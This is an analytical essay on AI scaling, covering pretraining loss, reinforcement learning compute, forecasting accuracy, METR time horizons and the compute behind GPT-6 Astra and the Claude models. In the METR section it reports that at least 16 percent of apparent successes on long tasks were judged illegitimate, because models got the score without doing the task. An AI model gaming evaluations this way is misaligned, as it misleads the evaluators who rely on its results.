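Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss puts a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A rule that banned base models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

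### Thinking time

Part of o3's advantage comes from the compute it uses to answer, which training totals don't include. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 10^14 operations to write a direct answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 4 × 10^15, or 41 times as much. A billion such answers would use about 4 × 10^24 operations, more than many capable models were trained with.

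The effects of training and thinking time are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning teaches the model to use the extra tokens well. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its solutions also became much longer during training, although the scoring did not reward length.

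More thinking helps only up to a point. OpenAI's o3-pro is a version of o3 that thinks for longer, and it scores 149 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 147 for o3. GPT-5 Pro is likewise only 0.3 points above GPT-5. Both differences are within the margin of error, though the index may hide some of the benefit because the best models had nearly solved some of its benchmarks.

A comparison at equal training compute therefore leaves out the compute used to generate each reply. If GPT-4.5 had ten times as many active parameters as o3, which is only a guess, a 500-token reply from GPT-4.5 would take as many operations as 5,000 tokens of thinking by o3. A user who wants a correct proof would usually be better off with o3's thinking, but GPT-4.5 might well be the better choice for a short piece of prose.

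### How reinforcement learning scales

Scaling laws for pretraining have existed since 2020, but for reinforcement learning there was little of the kind until late 2025. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments and found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

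Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R0 the success rate before it starts, and A the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's success rate starts at 20 percent and has a ceiling of 60 percent, M is 10,000 chip-hours, and B is 1. The success rate is then 24 percent after 1,000 chip-hours, 40 percent after 10,000, 56 percent after 100,000, and just under 60 percent after a million. The last tenfold increase in compute adds about 3 points, though a developer who had seen only the first part of the curve might expect a much larger gain.

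Khatri and colleagues found that some choices in the training recipe change the ceiling, while many others change only how quickly the model approaches it. One small change, calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. They also found that a recipe can look better in a short run but have a lower ceiling. Compute multipliers in pretraining can mislead developers in the same way.

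With their best recipe, they extended the curve from the earlier part of a run and accurately predicted its result at 100,000 chip-hours. This is encouraging, but the run was small by the standards of the leading companies. Even on the Blackwell chips in the earlier example, at 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 chip-hours come to 3.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a two-thousandth of 10^27. The curve also describes success only on problems similar to those in the training set, so it doesn't show whether the skill carries over to other work.

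DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows how much a small amount of reinforcement learning can improve a model. DeepSeek later reported that the reinforcement learning and related steps took 147,000 chip-hours, which would cost $294,000 at rental prices. Training the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, had taken 2.8 million chip-hours, so the later stage added about 5 percent. Neither chip-hour figure includes research or failed experiments.

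The 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3, based on its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. GPT-4.5 used between 19 and 64 times as many, depending on which estimate is right. Yet Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-R1 an ECI of 139 and GPT-4.5 an ECI of 137, a difference within the margins of error.

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which the compute for reinforcement learning had grown tenfold since Grok 3 and was about equal to the compute for pretraining. Grok 4 scored 147 on the ECI, against 139 for Grok 3. A gain of 8 or 9 points is substantial, but it only brought Grok 4 level with o3, which had come out three months earlier and used far less compute. Some of the gain must have come from the first part of the curve, where gains take little compute, because Grok 3 mini, a smaller reasoning model, had already scored 141.

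It is unclear how many operations xAI's budget represents. Epoch AI estimates totals of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which would leave little room for a reinforcement learning stage as large as pretraining. The estimates may be off, or xAI's chart may have counted chip time rather than operations. Chips perform fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning because they spend much of that time writing out attempts one token at a time.

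### Had pretraining stopped paying off?

By May 2025 there were two explanations for GPT-4.5's weak reception. The first was that the returns to pretraining had fallen, perhaps because developers were running out of good text. Redwood Research noted that neither GPT-4.5 nor Grok 3, the two largest known pretraining runs, seemed much better than models trained with far less compute. The second was that GPT-4.5 had a good base model but did not get comparably good training afterward, because reinforcement learning is slow and inconvenient on a model of that size. Redwood Research considered both explanations and did not choose between them.

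We can test the first explanation by estimating how much better GPT-4.5 should have been. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* did this by fitting the relationship between pretraining compute and performance in other models, and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend.

We can make a rougher check with the score equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are about 0.55 apart in the units of that equation and 13 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is worth about 23 points. The expected gains since the original GPT-4 are then

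Three times the compute: 0.168 × ln 3 × 23 = 4 points

Ten times the compute: 0.168 × ln 10 × 23 = 9 points

Two years of better algorithms: 0.297 × 2 × 23 = 14 points

The actual gain was 11 points, from 126 to 137. That is more than the extra compute alone should have given, and well short of the 18 to 23 points expected from compute and algorithms together. (The figure of 0.168 comes from only a few model families, so these are loose estimates.)

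The shortfall could have come from either part, but the algorithmic gain of 14 points is an average over the leading models of those years, many of which scored well because of reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, so nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. GPT-4.5 lacked most of that progress, which seems enough to explain the shortfall.

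Later models support this. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 and very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer that spends $2 million on later training can use the new methods to cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and get the same result. Epoch describes the factor of ten as rough and says it varies between benchmarks.

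GPT-5.5, from 2026, is a more direct test because its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's, as Mowshowitz also notes. Its predecessor GPT-5.4 had an ECI of 156, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 162, so GPT-5.5 was probably in between, about 20 points above GPT-4.5. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had another year to improve its reinforcement learning and never released a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's training. But a base model as good as GPT-4.5's could evidently support much higher scores than GPT-4.5 got.

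Pretraining also kept improving. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, so loss had not reached its floor in 2025. This is weaker evidence about the returns to compute, because OpenAI plotted the losses by date. Raschka said he would still like to see them plotted against training operations, since outsiders need that plot to tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

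So the claim that pretraining had stopped working looks wrong, but reinforcement learning did give more improvement per unit of compute in 2025. On Anthropic's index, going from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points with less than 10% more compute, while going from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 added 10 points with probably several times as much compute. OpenAI could have applied o3's training to GPT-4.5 and gotten both gains. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because experiments on such a large model would have taken too long at a time when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

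### The speed-up in 2024

Overall progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI rose almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Growth in time horizons sped up by 40 percent, with the change in October 2024. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the best reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models without reasoning. GPT-4.5 came out just under two years after GPT-4 and scored 11 points more, or about 6 a year, which matches the slower trend almost exactly.

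The dates don't match perfectly, since April 2024 is five months before the preview of o1, but a break in a noisy series is hard to date. At about the same time, developers also used more reinforcement learning, models started to write out long reasoning, and users began to pay for more compute per answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) acknowledges that these changes are difficult to tell apart.

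That report fitted several curves to earlier models' results on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. On the ECI, time horizons and a combined mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

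The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which the model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so a real change might have gone unnoticed. But the three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a program can check the answer. The faster rate may not apply to abilities such as negotiating a contract or running a business.

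The faster rate also depended on reinforcement learning starting from very little compute. That compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reinforcement learning starts at 5 percent of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, it matches pretraining in a little over five months. From then on, a developer can't triple it without roughly doubling the whole training budget. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that this growth could not last much more than a year. It expected OpenAI to then return to larger runs, and GPT-6 to probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27 operations, used between 5 and 16 times as much as GPT-4.5.

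## Forecasting contests and trend lines: how large the errors were

Since 2021, several groups have asked people for numerical, dated forecasts of AI progress and then scored them. Most of the questions are about the best score any model will reach on a benchmark by a certain date. Forecasters don't know how much compute that model will use, so they have to guess both how fast compute will grow and how fast algorithms will improve. On questions about ability, models have usually done better than forecast.

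### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores AI models would have reached on four benchmarks by each June from 2022 to 2025. The first predictions could be checked on June 30, 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Outcome (%) |
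|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems in mathematics | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Something Something v2, recognizing actions in videos | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the model | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent confidence intervals. Steinhardt admits in *AI forecasting two years in* that he and the experts he talked to also underestimated progress.

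Both surprises came mainly from better methods. The MMLU score came from Chinchilla, whereas Gopher, with about the same compute, had scored only three points above the forecast. The MATH score came from Minerva, which Google made by training PaLM further on mathematical text. PaLM solved about 9 percent of the problems, while Minerva solved 34 percent in a single attempt and 50 percent when it made many attempts and gave the most common answer. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had correctly predicted that substantial progress would need better algorithms, because accuracy rose so slowly with model size. Luck also played a part, since Google published Minerva on the day the forecasts came due.

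The forecasts for later years were further off. For June 2023, the forecasters expected an MMLU score about 23 points below GPT-4's score from that March. They expected MATH scores to reach 52 percent in June 2025, a level Minerva had nearly reached three years earlier.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A forecasting tournament in 2022 brought together 169 people, some experts in the subjects covered and others "superforecasters" with excellent records on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. Four of those 38 are about AI abilities.

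| What happened | Probability from experts (%) | Probability from superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score reached | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| The MMLU score reached | 25 | 7.2 |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they didn't simply expect all technology to move slowly. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' median was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

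Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend. This may be weak evidence about AI forecasting, because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

### The surveys for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on an AI Digest survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. The respondents were mostly junior and unusually bullish. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

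| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

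This group did much better than Steinhardt's. Its members may have benefited from seeing o3's results, which appeared while the survey was open and raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent. The RE-Bench forecast may also look more accurate than it was, because nobody had tested some of the strongest models of late 2025 on that benchmark.

The forecasters were less accurate on questions outside benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological, chemical and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. They overestimated public worry, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6 percent did.

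Forecasts for 2026 were too low again. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The best measured figure at the time was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. A model had already reached 3 hours that month, according to Todd's *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

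Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, joined the panel in August 2025. He forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best model scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also forecast 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and a model reached 53 percent a year before that date.

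The largest forecasting error in the record is about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Its AI agents had found the solution.

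AI Digest's survey for 2026 closes on December 31, but the prediction site Manifold runs markets on the same questions. In March, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of just under 4 months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a score of about 172. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, though later models may have reached the forecast. On these two questions at least, traders who had seen the recent speed-up did not obviously underestimate progress.

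### METR's trend line

Extending a trend avoids some human biases, but someone still has to choose which part of the past to extend. In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour, so the trend implied about 7 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had reached 27 hours, about four times what the trend implied, even though the models were tested on new and harder tasks.

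The seven-month figure described 2019 to 2025 well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found the same growth rate for the whole period, but much faster growth in recent years. The last column below extends each rate for one year from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in late 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time | Implied horizon in late 2026 |
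|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 onward | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 onward | 89 days | 92 hours |

The three lines differ by a factor of five after a year. The measured 27 hours is between the first two, so anyone who had switched to the fastest line would have greatly overestimated it. But results on the old and new tasks probably aren't comparable, since the 3.6-month doubling time that METR now reports would give 54 hours from the same starting point.

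Enlarging the task set had already shifted the trend once. The estimated horizon of an early GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to 12 hours. METR first published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and then corrected it to 12.0, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. On tasks longer than 8 hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate because the models had got the score without doing the task.

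The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same. The slope could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then seem shorter than they are.

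Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and early 2025, so the growth in their horizons exaggerates their progress in those years. The easy stretch can't explain the fast growth since then.

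Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to adjust for such a change. In January 2026 she calculated that the long-run trend would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent growth continued. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. The January forecast was more accurate than her later guess on the figures METR published in November, though the same reservation about the new tasks applies.

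### What if compute grows more slowly?

The trend line has no term for compute, so it can't predict what happens if developers stop enlarging their budgets so quickly. Whitfill and colleagues supplied one. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute through a power law, which gives

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where each growth rate is on a logarithmic scale and γ is a constant. They also assume that algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of the compute that developers spend on experiments. If both kinds of compute grow together, the horizon's growth is proportional to theirs. For example, if compute grows fourfold a year and the horizon doubles every 7 months, then slowing compute to twofold a year would stretch the doubling time to 14 months.

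An analysis based on OpenAI's spending projections found that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay was seven years.

Tests by Whitfill and colleagues within the Llama and Qwen families support the power law when the algorithm stays the same. The link between algorithms and experimental compute is much less certain, and recent progress fits it badly. For the doubling time to fall from 7 months to 3.6 with the same constants, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold a year to about fifteenfold, but the largest known runs kept growing about fourfold. Reasoning models are a likely reason for the difference. Whitfill and colleagues also note that their model doesn't account for AI speeding up research.

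### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two people who helped write the scenario, measured progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so something expected after 12 months took about 18. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to 75 percent. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

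In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that he had seen good arguments for an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025. METR's first estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was 2.3 hours. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo overestimated progress on RE-Bench in the 2025 survey, and it was one of the questions he did worst on.

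Predictions by famous people have a worse record. By August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them, and four had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably the least careful. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in 6 months usually took 6 to 18 months.

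Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades an older survey of AI researchers, who made similar errors. The median researcher expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022, but it had not done so when Asterisk graded the predictions.

A forecast can also be right about a benchmark but much too high for the work that the benchmark is supposed to represent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from ECI scores with the lengths of the tasks that models completed in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to using METR's trend line to predict when AI will automate research, but it doesn't refute the line as a measure of progress on METR's own tasks, which are tidier than most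 real work.

### Bias or spread?

The table counts forecasts that groups of people made about a specific ability and whose outcomes are now known. "Close" means within 3 percentage points, or 0.03 on RE-Bench.

| Forecasts | Too low | Close | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, answers for June 2022 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Digest's survey for 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
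| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Survey of AI researchers, December 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 3 | 2 |

If high and low misses were equally likely and independent, the chance of at least 12 low misses out of 14 would be less than 1 percent. They aren't independent, since MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath each appear twice and one new method can cause several misses at once. Still, none of the five groups had more high misses than low ones. Panels and contest entrants were biased toward forecasts that were too low, while people who wrote scenarios of fast progress or ran AI companies tended to forecast too high.

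### Why the forecasts were low

New methods arrived during the forecast period, as with Minerva and Chinchilla. Forecasters can't know which method will arrive, but they can notice that one usually does and make more allowance for it in their predictions.

Many forecasters also kept their predictions too close to the figures they had. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast one continued. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar adjustment, cutting their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5, still longer than METR's latest figure of 3.6. In the 2025 survey, the revenue question listed an OpenAI figure that was already four months old. Updating it would have removed only part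 of the error, because revenue then grew almost fivefold in a year.

Todd also mistakenly expected a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark to be followed by a rise from 10 to 12 percent. On the logarithmic scale that Ruan and colleagues used for scores, going from 2 to 4 percent is a step of 0.71, and a step of the same size from 10 percent reaches about 18 percent.

For Cybench, some forecasters argued that the test was hard but didn't consider how fast scores were rising. Others thought companies would hide high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high, forecasters expected developers to train for the test and scores to climb quickly to the top. Epoch AI considers those arguments sound and suspects the error was partly due to chance.

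Some of the ranges were too narrow because Hypermind's site limited how wide a distribution people could enter, but this explains little of the MATH result. Lifland, who entered the contest, thought that even without the limit he would very likely have put a score of 50 percent above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, for an unrestricted forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The June 2022 score was already at about their 75th percentile for 2026.

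### Questions about compute

Far fewer forecasts of compute have been scored. Steinhardt's contest included two questions about compute, but he left them out when he scored the first year. The longest test is Cotra's 2020 forecast, which was much more accurate about growth in physical compute than in algorithmic efficiency.

AI 2027 erred in the other direction. In its account of late 2025, the leading company has already released a model trained with 10^27 operations. The largest known training run of that year, Grok 4, used about half that many operations, and the first run near 10^27 came in 2026.

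That error in compute corresponds to a small difference in ability. According to the score equation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, halving the compute lowers a model's ECI score by about 3 points. The best reasoning models have been gaining that much every two or three months. A forecaster who knew in 2021 exactly how many operations Chinchilla and Minerva would take would still have had to predict how DeepMind and Google would use them.

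## 2026: a run near 10^27, and strong models trained with under a tenth of that

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which took nearly 10^27 operations to train, according to a New York Times count based on Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI then published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, and Jared Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss curve. In December Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Together these disclosures are the best evidence so far about what a run near 10^27 achieves, although the operation counts are estimates or upper limits.

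### What the larger run produced

OpenAI told reporters that Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). That fits the estimate of nearly 10^27 operations, but a wide range of other totals would fit too. In the earlier example, 100,000 Blackwell chips needed 116 days for 10^27 operations. A 60-day run would give 5 × 10^26, and 116 days of 8-bit arithmetic would give 2 × 10^27. An outsider who doesn't know the length of the run or the number format can't narrow the total to within less than a factor of about four.

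OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", and on some tests it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath as 98 percent. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Indexes that combine many tests show a smaller gain. The table shows Epoch AI's ECI and the index from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

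| Model | ECI, earlier edition | ECI, November 2026 | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | | 66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 174 | |

Epoch AI changed its statistical method between the two editions, but this moved the scores of strong models by only about 1 point on average (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Astra's rise of 3 points therefore probably has another cause as well, such as newly added test results. The new method gives a 99 percent probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, yet Fable 5.1 is 5 points ahead on the other index. That probability covers only uncertainty about how the models do on Epoch AI's selection of tests, and a different selection can reverse the order.

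We can check whether Astra is about as good as its compute suggests, using the same rough conversion to ECI points as for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 came out 13 months before Astra, scored 150, and very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations, Astra had at least 16 times as much compute as GPT-5. The expected gains are

16 times the compute: 0.168 × ln 16 × 23 = 11 points

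13 months of better algorithms: 0.297 × 1.08 × 23 = 7 points

The total is 18 points, and the actual gain was 16 in the earlier edition and 19 in the later one. The close match is partly luck, because the figure of 0.168 is very uncertain. With the higher estimate for GPT-4.5, the compute part could be as low as 6 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose compute isn't public, had already gained 12 of the 16 points before Astra.

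An overall index partly hides Astra's improvements over Sol. Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored 2 points higher on coding tasks while writing a third as many tokens. On a test of factual knowledge, its hallucination rate fell from 92 to 51 percent. But it did worse than Sol on tasks from 44 occupations, and slightly worse on customer support and reasoning over long documents. OpenAI changed the later training as well as the amount of compute, so we can't tell which of these changes came from the larger run.

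### Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations

Kaplan's disclosure covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes a further remark that many of them used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. It also reports that Sam McCandlish, Kaplan's co-author on the 2020 scaling laws, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

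The training compute of Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, is not public and may exceed 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute on the forum LessWrong, argued in a comment under the post that the statement is consistent with both models having exceeded that limit. Nesov thinks Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably trained with less than 10^26, Opus 5 possibly was, and Opus 5.5 probably was not.

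Fable 5.2's score of 174 against Astra's 169 therefore doesn't show that Anthropic got a better model from a tenth of the compute. If the two models used equal compute, the 5-point lead implies, by the rough conversion, that Anthropic's methods had a compute multiplier of 3.6 relative to OpenAI's. If Fable 5.2 took 3 × 10^26 operations and Astra took 10^27, the multiplier would be 12. Outsiders can't tell which multiplier is closer to the truth.

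A comparison with xAI's Grok 4 is safer. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025. Any model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must have been more capable than Grok 4, so a Claude model that did so with less than 10^26 operations got a better result with under a fifth of the compute. The estimate for Grok 4 could be too high, and xAI may have trained it inefficiently. Still, the gap is large enough that better algorithms, broadly defined to include data and reinforcement learning, probably explain a good part of it.

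Opus 5 and Astra score about the same on Artificial Analysis's coding index, with each model running in its own developer's harness. If Nesov's guess about Opus 5 is right, it was trained with less than a tenth of Astra's compute. But at the settings tested, Opus 5 generated five times as many tokens as Astra. Some of OpenAI's gain from the larger run may have been shorter answers rather than higher scores.

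Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected organizations in April 2026, showed that one ability can improve faster than others. Epoch AI and METR both tested it before release. In a June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. In November, Fable 5.2's overall ECI score was also above the trend for earlier reasoning models. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute either model took, so we can't say whether these results came from unusually large training runs or unusually good methods.

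Anthropic's internal version of the ECI agrees closely with the public one on some older models, but it is a poor guide to how far a new model is from Epoch AI's trend. It uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and shares too few benchmarks with the public version for a direct comparison.

### Did algorithms matter more than compute?

Kaplan makes the broader claim that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This goes somewhat further than the public estimates. Ho and colleagues attributed about half of the rise in the best available benchmark score to better algorithms and data. By the same conversion, compute accounted for more than half of Astra's gain over GPT-5. The balance may differ between the two companies, with OpenAI relying more on a very large run in 2026 and Anthropic more on better methods.

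Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Final runs can still be small, because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. If a company runs 500 experiments of 10^24 operations each to find an algorithm that cuts training compute by a factor of 4, the search takes 5 × 10^26 operations. The company can then train a model with 10^26 operations instead of 4 × 10^26, but it has used 6 × 10^26 in total. It saves compute overall if it also uses the algorithm in later runs.

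Outsiders have little evidence to check the claim against. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's evidence when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

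Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5 through distillation. If so, its own training could have used under 10^26 operations, while the total including Mythos 5's training is well above that.

### OpenAI's loss series

Jakub Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models on November 22. OpenAI measured them all on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki argued that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding AI progress as a whole. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that tests of particular skills soon stop distinguishing between models as scores approach 100 percent, while loss has remained informative.

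The table combines values from that article and overfeed.news. The middle column is e^(−loss), the typical probability that a model assigns to the actual next token.

| Loss | Typical probability | Model, or abilities that Pachocki connects with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 0.37 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 0.40 | GPT-4; productive reasoning in steps |
| below 0.80 | above 0.45 | "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
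| about 0.76 | 0.47 | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
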